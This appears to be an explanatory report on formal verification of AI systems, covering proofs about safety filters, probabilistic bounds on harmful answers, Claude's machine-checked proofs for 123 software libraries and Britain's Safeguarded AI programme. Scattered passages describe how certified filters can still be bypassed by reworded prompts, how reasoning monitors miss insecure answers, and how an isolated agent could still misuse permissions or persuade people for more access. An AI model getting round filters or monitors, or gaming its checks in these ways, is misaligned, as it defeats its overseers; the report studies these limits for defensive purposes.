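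The classifiers take as input sentence embeddings from a language model called Sentence-BERT. An embedding is a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. The benchmark's designers took a sentence, changed letters and words, and had another language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. They then took the smallest box containing the embeddings of all these variants, which spans the lowest to the highest value of each number. A verifier has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. In the 2026 contest, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the embeddings had 30 numbers and each classifier had 128 hidden units. Verifiers had up to 20 seconds for each of the 1,080 boxes.

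These proofs start from the embedding, so they do not cover Sentence-BERT. Casadio and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between boxes and sentences the embedding gap. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, and a new wording of the same question may fall outside the box. A box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. For example, Vicuna rephrased a user's question about whether they were chatting with a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence is in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

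Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer real sentences. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes built from reworded sentences were easier to verify and contained more real sentences than regions of a fixed size around each sentence. An earlier paper on the method, *ANTONIO* (2023), reported that a plain two-layer network recognised questions about robots with 93% accuracy and that existing verifiers could easily handle the network. It concluded that simply running the verifiers would give no more assurance than measuring the network's accuracy.

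### Verifying the last layer of a safety filter

Many chatbots have a safety filter, a separate model that reads messages and blocks those that look harmful. The evidence that such filters work comes from red teaming. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to provide formal guarantees instead. Their co-author Luca Arnaboldi also helped create safeNLP.

The filters that Kezins and colleagues studied have two parts. A transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, converts the text into a vector, or list of numbers, x. A final layer then computes a weighted sum, z = w·x + b, and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), to get a score between 0 and 1. The filter blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues verified only the final layer.

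To define a harmful region, they ran 10,000 harmful records from Toxigen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about social groups, through each filter's transformer. They then rotated the axes so that a box would fit the resulting vectors more tightly, and drew the smallest box around them. Rotating the weights the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the rotation introduces no error.

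The final layer is simple enough for the verifier to calculate the lowest score in the box exactly. The sigmoid always rises with z, so the lowest score occurs where z is lowest. Each number in the vector contributes its own term to z, so the verifier can minimise the terms separately, using the lower end of a number's range if its weight is positive and the upper end if its weight is negative.

Suppose x consists of two numbers, with x1 between 1 and 3 and x2 between 0 and 1, and z = 2 × x1 − x2. The lowest z is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. The filter blocks everything in the box if the threshold is 0.5, but the box contains a counterexample if the threshold is 0.8. Interval bounds are exact for a single weighted sum like this one.

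Kezins and colleagues trained three filters, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows each filter's results at the threshold that best balanced missed harmful records against false alarms.

| Filter | Accuracy on 200 test records | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful records | Result for the box | Share of the fitted distribution above the threshold |
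|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.0% | 0.48 | 0.070 | Counterexample | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 0.37 | 0.002 | Counterexample | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | 0.80 | 0.003 | Counterexample | 80% |

All three filters failed the box test, but ordinary testing on the harmful records would have exposed the same failures, as readable text. The box encloses all 10,000 of those records, and each filter had already scored at least one of them far below its threshold. Kezins and colleagues correctly present the low scores as confirmation that the counterexamples are real. A developer can learn something new from the box test only if the filter blocks every record used to build the box.

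The filters also failed when Kezins and colleagues drew several smaller boxes around clusters of similar records. These failures are less predictable, because the clustering method can leave stray records outside every box. But a counterexample found this way is a vector that nobody can turn back into a prompt, and some of these vectors may not correspond to any text.

The boxes also fit harmful text poorly. In a separate check, Kezins and colleagues built each box from 9,900 harmful records and tested it on 100 others. Llama's single box contained only 23% of the new records. The researchers attribute this low share to the way the larger model spreads out its representations of harm, but the length of the vectors may explain much of it. Each Llama-3.1-8B vector has 4,096 numbers, and a new record has about a 2 in 9,900 chance of falling outside the range of the earlier records on any one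 of them. If the numbers varied independently, more than half of new records would fall outside the box on at least one number.

GPT-2's box contained 83% of the new harmful records, but also many harmless ones. To pass the test, the filter would have had to block the harmless ones too.

Kezins and colleagues also tried a probabilistic method, fitting one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the harmful vectors. Because a weighted sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, a short formula gives the share of the fitted distribution that scores above the threshold (the table's last column). This is not the share of real harmful prompts that the filter would block. With a threshold of 0.13, BERT's share rises to 100%, yet at least one known harmful record scores only 0.070 and would still get through.

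At that threshold, BERT's filter also blocks 59 of the 100 harmless test records. A filter that blocked every message would get a perfect certificate, so this kind of certificate means little without the false alarm rate.

Neither method covers the transformer, so a reworded or translated prompt could still get past a certified filter. The certificates also cover only the kind of hate speech in Toxigen, not text that assists with weapons, violates privacy or encourages self-harm.

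The safeNLP proofs also leave out the transformer, but they are more informative because each box covers only one sentence and its variants. If the classifier gets one sentence wrong, only the proof for that sentence's box fails, and the share of proved boxes still indicates how reliable the classifier is. A single box around 10,000 records cannot be proved if the filter misses even one of them.

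### Getting through an attention layer

To include the transformer in a proof, a verifier has to bound the output of the transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. For each token, an attention layer scores every token it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values. If token j has score s_j, its weight is e^(s_j) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the scored tokens. Raising one score therefore lowers all the other weights. Verifiers usually replace this formula with a loose approximation, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

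Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved part of this problem exactly. Given the range of each score and a fixed number for each token's contribution to the result, a verifier must find the lowest possible weighted average of those contributions. They proved that this minimum occurs when each score is at the top or bottom of its range, which leaves 2^128 combinations for 128 tokens.

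Sorting the tokens from lowest contribution to highest reduces the number of combinations the verifier has to check to 129. In one of the best combinations, the tokens up to some point in the list all have their highest scores and the rest all have their lowest, so the verifier only has to find that point. No method that uses only the ranges and contributions can give a tighter bound.

The method was tested on small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. For a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, using 49 patches per image, it certified 92.5% of correctly classified images against small changes to the pixels, compared with 46.5% for the standard method. For a model that recognises all ten digits, using 16 patches and the same size of change, it certified only 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for the standard method.

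On a fuller model that classifies pictures of clothing, and under somewhat smaller changes, the method raised the share of all test images certified from 5.6% to 14.0%. Much of the remaining looseness comes from treating the scores as independent, although they all depend on the same image.

Like the safeNLP proofs, these certificates cover every input in a region, but they also include the attention layer. The models have only one transformer block, compared with 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and none of them processes text. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi ran their main tests in ordinary rounded arithmetic, but their proofs assume exact arithmetic.

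### Bounding the chance of a bad answer to one prompt

Other researchers analyze the whole language model, but only for a fixed prompt, and ask how likely it is to break a rule. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

Suppose a model replies "No" and stops 70% of the time, begins with "Sure" 20% of the time, and begins with something else 10% of the time. If "No" doesn't break the rule, the chance of an acceptable answer is between 70% and 100%. Suppose the verifier then finds that three-quarters of the answers beginning with "Sure" break the rule. The chance of an acceptable answer is now between 75% and 85%, with the range remaining because the last 10% is unexplored.

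In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) built such trees for models including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Their tool follows only the most likely tokens at each step and combines the rest into a single "other" outcome. It then passes the tree to a model checker, a program that can compute properties such as the exact probability of reaching biased text. For Gemma, the three most likely tokens account for about 90% of the probability at an average step. If every step keeps 90%, the tree covers only 35% of the probability after ten tokens and 12% after twenty. A rare harmful answer is very likely to be in the part that the tree leaves out.

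*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier of the same name that always explores the most probable unfinished answer next. The verifier counts all unexplored probability as uncertain, so its bounds are valid whenever the search stops. The paper proves that no other search order can resolve every answer above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

The tests covered five models with downloadable weights, from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The three rules prohibited answers containing any of 3,294 leaked email addresses, certain kinds of insecure code, or text that a particular classifier rates as toxic. The tests used 300 prompts for each rule and limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a rule-breaking answer was above 10%, and safe otherwise.

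On the toxicity prompts, BEAVER certified 279 as risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one as safe, and left 20 undecided. Random sampling of answers, with the same computing budget, certified only 34 as risky. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 54 prompts as risky and 142 as safe. Its advantage over random sampling was smaller on insecure code, where it certified 155 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 130. Each prompt took about two minutes.

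A 10% limit on the chance of a bad answer would be far too lenient for help with weapons, and a strict limit is much harder to certify. To prove that the chance is below one in a million, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. On the toxicity prompts, it left an average of 22% unresolved for Qwen3-4B. The search also gets harder as answers get longer, and a realistic answer may have hundreds of tokens.

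Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, looked for harmful answers that are too rare for sampling to find. They compared the model's internal vectors for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, then used the difference to steer the search towards harmful branches. The probabilities of the harmful answers found add up to a lower bound on the true probability that the model gives a harmful answer. If the steering works badly, the bound will be lower but still valid.

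They reported results for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 3B. Each experiment used one fixed prompt. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no harmful answers. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, the new method proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 1.3 in a million. If users sent that prompt a billion times, they would get at least 1,300 harmful answers on average.

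For Phi-4, the highest minimum was about 3 in 100 trillion, while sampling could only show, with 95% confidence, that the probability was below 28%, so the true value could be almost anywhere in between. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, so a warning that mentioned one would also count.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of this method and found that BEAVER certified more prompts as risky. The other method could not certify any prompts as safe because it gives no upper limit on harm.

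### From one prompt to a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues also extended their results to a larger set of prompts. They paired each request with 100 to 200 system prompts designed to draw out bad answers, then randomly sampled 300 of these pairs for each rule. BEAVER's result for each pair is exact, but the conclusion about the whole set is statistical because it is based on a random sample.

With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email set were risky for every model. For insecure code, every model was risky on at least 27% of the prompts, and Llama-3.3-70B was risky on at least 46%. These percentages apply only to that collection of attacks.

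Wadhwa and colleagues used the same method to test whether a reasoning model's answer follows from its chain of thought. For two models, they sampled 50 chains for each of ten coding prompts. Among the chains that drafted secure code, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to an answer with more than a 10% chance of being insecure, a risk that a monitor reading only the reasoning would have missed.

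### The argument against universal proof

None of these methods proves that a language model behaves well on every prompt. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, explain why such a proof is infeasible for a verifier that can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. If the model could fail on any one text and the verifier knows nothing about how it treats different texts, the verifier may have to try every text. For prompts of 20 tokens, that means up to 10^100 queries.

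A verifier with access to the weights does not face this limit, because it can reason about a whole set of inputs at once. However, its bounds become too loose in a deep transformer. Better methods may tighten them, so loose bounds are a weaker argument that verification is impossible. Even with perfect bounds, the problem of defining harm would remain.

Agarwal and colleagues respond to their own argument by saying that verification can work when the inputs have enough structure. For example, a banking assistant that accepts only 50 commands, each of which can apply to any of 1,000 accounts, has 50,000 possible inputs. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, testing all of them amounts to a proof. This guarantee no longer holds if customers can type freely.

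They also suggest replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a simpler mathematical machine with a finite number of states and a weight on each move between them. Computer scientists already know how to verify many properties of these machines. Agarwal and colleagues describe how to approximate a one-layer transformer this way. The method fills in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. With 100,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, the table would have about 10^20 entries.

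Agarwal and colleagues also propose a test of whether a model's outputs match a known automaton. The test needs only samples of the outputs, so an outsider could in principle run it without the weights. But for a realistic vocabulary and texts of 20 tokens, it would need almost as many samples as there are possible texts. They have not tried either method on a real language model.

### What two organisations could exchange

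A certificate is useful to another organisation only if that organisation can recheck the result and agrees with what the certificate covers. The table shows what this would require for the main methods.

| Method | What a result covers | Largest model tested | What a recipient needs to recheck it |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Every point in a box around one sentence's variants | Classifier with 128 hidden units | The classifier, the boxes and a trusted verifier |
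| Kezins and colleagues | Every point in a box around known harmful records | Final layer of a filter with 8 billion parameters | The final layer and the box, plus the transformer and records to check the box itself |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Every small change to one image | Image model with one transformer block | The whole model and the verifier |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | One prompt, or a distribution of prompts | 70 billion parameters | The whole model, the prompts and the program that judges answers |
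| Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt | 14 billion parameters | The whole model, the prompt and the program that judges answers |

The filter certificate looks easiest to exchange, because the recipient can repeat the calculation in a fraction of a second with only the final layer's weights, the threshold and the box. But a dishonest sender could choose a box in which every vector scores high and none comes from a harmful prompt. The recipient could supply the harmful prompts itself, but it would still need the transformer to check that the sender had converted them into vectors correctly.

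BEAVER's results are easier to recheck than to find. The sender can show that a prompt is risky by listing rule-breaking answers whose probabilities add up to more than 10%, or that it is safe by listing acceptable answers whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. The recipient runs the model on each listed answer, multiplies the token probabilities and applies the agreed rule, without repeating the search. Both sides have to use the same settings, and small rounding differences could change the result for a prompt close to the limit.

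A list of rule-breaking answers may contain leaked addresses or dangerous instructions, so the sender may not want to publish it. Kezins and colleagues likewise recommend treating results for individual filters as sensitive.

Access to the weights is the main obstacle for rival developers. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they used public APIs, which would not have been enough for BEAVER. Each company could run the verifier on its own models, but the other would have to trust the result. They could instead give a government institute access to the weights and agree with it on the prompts, the judging program and the acceptable level of risk. The institute could then confirm the results without passing either company's weights to the other.

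Researchers don't need a developer's permission to certify models with public weights. Wadhwa and colleagues, at an American university, certified results for three Chinese Qwen models. They suggest that developers publish such figures with their models, so that anyone who adopts a model can recompute them for the prompts they expect to receive.

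## Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal verification works much better on ordinary software than on language models, and AI has recently made it far cheaper. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for example to compress files. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough.

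### How Claude turned tests into theorems

A proof needs a specification, which usually takes experts a long time to write. Anthropic and Theorem avoided that work by choosing libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with fuzzers. These libraries already have fuzz tests, which are short programs that pass arbitrary bytes to some of a library's functions. Claude had to prove that no input crashes the test, while a fuzzer only searches for inputs that do.

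Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), who work at the National University of Singapore and were not part of the project, describe the procedure in *Pre-QED*. First, a compiler turns the library and its test into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For code in C and C++, the compiler adds checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes. Other software then combines this program with Theorem's formal description of RISC-V and Linux, and generates the theorem to be proved. Claude writes only the proof, in a language called Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

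When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved a new theorem about the patched version. The easiest way to stop a program from crashing is to make it do nothing, so the project penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs each patch affected, and logged and audited every patch. Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzers are unlikely to find because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

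Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests and run to 180 million lines. Claude did not succeed on every test it tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications that it could not prove.

### What the theorem for cJSON covers

One of the 123 libraries is cJSON, about 4,000 lines of code that read and write JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. Its theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program ends normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion (a check a programmer wrote into the code). This holds wherever the program's data is stored in memory and however the operating system responds, within the limits of Theorem's description of Linux.

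The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and anyone who wants a higher one can generate a new theorem and prove it.

The theorem applies only to single-threaded programs, which carry out one sequence of instructions at a time. It does not cover bugs that arise when several threads change the same data at once. It also assumes a fixed amount of memory.

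According to Lim and colleagues, cJSON's test calls 6.5% of the functions that the library offers to other programs, compared with an average of 22.1% for the 29 libraries they examined. This is a rough measure of how much of the library is tested, because the functions the test calls may call others internally, and programmers tend to write fuzz tests for the functions that handle untrusted data.

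A proof that a JSON reader never crashes does not show that it reads numbers correctly. But some fuzz tests also check results, for example that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Proving that such a test never fails proves that property as well.

### The comparison with seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers needed about two person-years to build it and 20 to verify it. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the size of the proof as 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, a ratio of 23 to 1.

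Anthropic says its project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. If all 15 people named on the announcement had worked on it full time for four weeks, the 123 libraries would have taken a little over one person-year. This estimate leaves out computing, and Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the things that still have to improve. The estimate may also leave out the time Theorem needed to describe RISC-V and Linux formally.

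The saving is very large, but seL4's developers proved much more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, and that experts spent years on that specification. Anthropic and Theorem reused existing tests and mostly proved that programs do not crash. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the two projects did prove different things.

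### Why a rival could accept these proofs

A company or government that distrusts Anthropic can run Rocq's kernel on the published proofs itself, so it does not matter that an AI wrote them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is especially suitable for language models because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the agent can try again. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a proof about one part of a compiler. The researchers guided and reviewed the work but wrote none of the Rocq proof.

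The recipient has to read the fuzz test, which is short, and understand what the general theorem means. It does not have to read the proofs, which are typically about 600,000 lines each. Because software generates the theorem, a recipient with that software can generate it independently and confirm that Claude proved the same one.

Outsiders can check the proofs for only some of the libraries. Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the 123, so a rival has to take Anthropic's word for the other 91. Anthropic said it would publish proofs for code that needed no changes. It may be holding back the rest because a patch reveals where the bug is, and many users may not have installed the patch yet.

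Even a recipient who reruns the checker has to trust the following:

- The specification has to match what people want from the software.
- Theorem's description of RISC-V and Linux has to be accurate. If a real system does something that the description leaves out, the program could still crash.
- Rocq's kernel has to be sound, and the computer that runs it has to work correctly. The recipient can at least use its own computer.
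- The compiler matters if the proof is about source code, because a faulty compiler can introduce bugs. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this risk by proving theorems about the compiled programs. seL4's developers extended their proof to compiled code on RISC-V, as microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) explains.
- The processor has to follow its instruction set. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* describes a proof, with some caveats, that the design of one RISC-V processor does so. Anyone can rerun it with free tools, but it cannot show that a factory built the chip to that design.
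- The program in use has to be the one in the proof.

The proofs usually don't cover the versions of these libraries that people run. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and combine them with a different standard library. Ordinary copies also usually lack the extra memory checks found in the verified versions. The proofs are still good evidence about the source code that both versions share.

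Leip's team is trying to close this gap for x86, which is harder to verify. The RISC-V routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the simpler standard library that Anthropic and Theorem used, while the optimised routine that Leip's team had to handle has 316. The team has published a proof that covers a complete run of one x86 program, but it assumes the exact processor the team used and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory.

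A recipient can make sure its own computers run the verified program, but it would need compliance checking to find out what a rival runs.

### A correct proof that misses a bug

Lim and colleagues wrote a small example library to show how a valid proof can mislead. The library lets a program open a block of data, read it in pieces and close it. Each read should stop at the end of the data, but the library compares each request's size with the total size of the data, not the amount left.

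Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice. The first read leaves only 24 bytes for the second, but the library still copies 40 because 40 is less than 64. The last 16 come from whatever is next in memory, which could be a password. The fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it, so it never triggers the bug. The theorem that the test never crashes is therefore true, and someone who sees only the label "verified" will think the library is safe.

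A specification can also be worthless because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to translate the deliberately wrong algebra "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The right answer is 45. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false conclusion became provable.

Similar confusion arises in real products. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026) later had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the proofs established strong properties of only certain parts. Keles (2026) proposes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people drop the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved.

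### Who could review a specification

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with "verification harnesses", test programs that cover every permitted way of using a library. A harness treats its input as a list of instructions for which functions to call and with what values, and skips any call the library's rules forbid. For the faulty library, one possible input causes two 40-byte reads, so the no-crash theorem would be false and trying to prove it would expose the bug.

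Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write harnesses for 29 of the libraries with public proofs, then checked the harnesses by hand against the documentation. The average share of functions called rose from 22.1% to 89.3%, and testing with the new harnesses revealed new bugs. Proving the new theorems will be harder, because a proof has to cover any number of calls in any permitted order. They have published the harnesses as a challenge for others.

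Rival organisations could review such harnesses together, because the code is public, both sides may already depend on it, and neither has to reveal anything about its models. A library's maintainers know how others should use it, and each rival's red team could look for a permitted use that the harness leaves out. AI reviewers alone would not be enough. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI reviewers missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

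An open project of roughly this kind already exists. In November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services launched a contest to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes the contest as crowdsourced and open to several verification tools.

Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which many programs use to encrypt internet connections, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and the harness would have been too long to check properly. Reviewers would probably have to divide the specification for a library this large into parts.

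### Software around AI models

Proofs about conventional software can cover the programs that isolate, run or monitor a model, but they do not show that the model will refuse a dangerous request.

seL4 shows what a proof about isolation can provide. *Proof that seL4 enforces integrity established for RISC-V* explains that an attack on or from an untrusted part of the system cannot compromise the critical parts. If a developer ran an AI agent as an untrusted part, the agent could not get at the critical parts by exploiting the kernel. It could still misuse anything it had permission to do, such as sending email, or persuade a person to give it more access.

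Work has begun on verifying the software that runs AI models. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the startup SF-Tensor is formalising PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's graphics chips, in Lean. It aims to prove that GPU kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on these chips, are correct. Such a proof could show that a faster kernel computes what its developer intended, but not that the model's answers are true or safe.

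In September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus discussed a test by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in the formal language Lean and sometimes in TLA+, another formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs, including timing errors between processes.

The fixes are useful, but they do not prove that the toolkit is correct, because Claude wrote the formal version by interpreting the code and may have left something out. In a separate test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially returned the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such specifications from leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching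 the real program. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code with a fixed, tested program instead, or at least running the formal version and the original on the same inputs to look for differences.

For a monitor, a proof could show that every message from an agent passes through a safety filter before it reaches a tool, and that the agent cannot switch the filter off. The proof would not show whether the filter recognises harmful messages, which developers still have to test mainly by red teaming.

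## The proposal to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

A proof about a program covers what the program computes, but much of the harm that people fear from AI would happen outside the computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to extend proofs to an AI system's effects on the world. The 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Their approach has three parts:

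- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The system's output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

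### A worked example: keeping a power grid stable

Suppose a neural network controls the frequency of a power grid, which should stay close to 50 hertz. Let x be the deviation from 50. Once a second, the network reads x and tells generators to raise or lower their output, which changes the frequency by u(x). Changes in demand add a disturbance, d. The world model is:

next x = x + u(x) + d, where d is always between −0.1 and 0.1

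The specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier has to prove that x + u(x) lies between −0.4 and 0.4 for every x in that range. If this holds, no permitted disturbance can push the frequency out of range in the next second. The same argument applies to every later second, so this one check covers unlimited time if the grid starts within the range. The network has a single input, so the verifiers from the yearly competition could probably handle it easily.

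The model allows any pattern of demand within the limits instead of predicting when people will switch on their kettles. The proof covers every such pattern. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way in general, because an accurate and readable model of a person may be impossible.

A direct proof may be too difficult for a real grid because it has many interacting machines. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes having AI search for certificates instead. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number always falls until the grid reaches its normal state, the grid is stable. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check.

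The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a system that passes the proof stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With one-second steps, a year has about 31.5 million steps. If ε is one in a billion, the grid stays within its limits all year with a probability of at least about 97%. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is about 92% for one day but practically zero for a year.

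Engineers can add a monitor that compares the real disturbances with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system when they don't match. But the monitor can react only after a mismatch has occurred. If a power station fails and d is −0.3, x could fall from −0.4 to −0.7 before the backup takes over. The main controller therefore needs a larger safety margin than the simple proof requires.

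### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table lists the lowest- and highest-ranked options for each part, and some in between.

| Part | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited; 4: models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
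| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 1: the intuitions of human judges; 3: hand-written rules for a few simple properties; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 4: automated red teaming; 9: a proof, or a sound limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

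They think levels 8 to 10 are necessary for strong guarantees from a verifier, so even good automated red teaming falls well short. At level 8, testers know how much they have left untested when they stop.

A system can mix levels. The grid controller would have a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier, and its designers might model the sensors much more strictly than the customers.

### Britain's attempt to build it

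The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, runs the Safeguarded AI programme to develop these ideas. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has £59 million in funding. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, who usually goes by "davidad", and will finish at the end of 2027.

Dalrymple originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy with mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its decisions. The plan had three parts: tools, machine learning and applications. In June 2025 ARIA advertised £18 million for a single team to lead the machine-learning part (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025).

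ARIA cancelled that part a few months later and moved the £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough.

In spring 2026 Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann, another of the 2024 co-authors. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* describes the handover as part of the agency's policy of fixed terms. In her May plan, Ammann gives a second reason for changing course: an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme now tries to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity.

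Many groups could share the tools, which will be open source or under similarly permissive licences by default. ARIA is paying for a common language for describing software, physical machines, chance events and neural networks together. A database would store the models, specifications and proofs, and would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. Teams and their AI agents could work on separate copies and merge them later. If two changes conflicted, the database would identify the rule they broke, which is more useful than a list of differing lines. Other tools would help people find hidden assumptions in a specification.

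ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) set aside £20 million for three to six teams that will write security software with machine-checked proofs, plus an independent red team. In each eight-week cycle, the teams will build for six weeks, the red team will attack for one, and everyone will spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. ARIA wants the red team to expose gaps in the specifications, the lists of threats and the assumptions behind the proofs. The first projects were due to start in September 2026.

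The new focus avoids the hardest part of the original plan, which was modelling people and ecosystems. ARIA considers only attacks that work by sending data to a computer, so the world model only has to describe computers. This scope excludes phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks from hardware. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would not prevent most of the cost.

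### Can people specify harm?

The full proposal depends on four premises: people can specify harm, they can model the world well enough, they can find proofs with acceptable effort, and the system in use is the one that was proved safe. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) disputes all four, at least for the near future and for the most serious threats.

On the first premise, Dickson uses the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so it is hard to write an exact rule for which chatbot answers misinform. A system can also satisfy a simple rule in a harmful way. The grid controller could keep the frequency in range by cutting off a hospital, and the proof would still be valid.

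Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a measure which usually tracks harm can stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. They reply that this difficulty isn't unique to their approach, because almost every approach to AI safety has to state what the system should aim for. They also suggest cautious rules that forbid some harmless actions, and expect AI to help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young thinks the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. If so, better AI will not remove them, although narrow rules like the frequency limit will still be possible.

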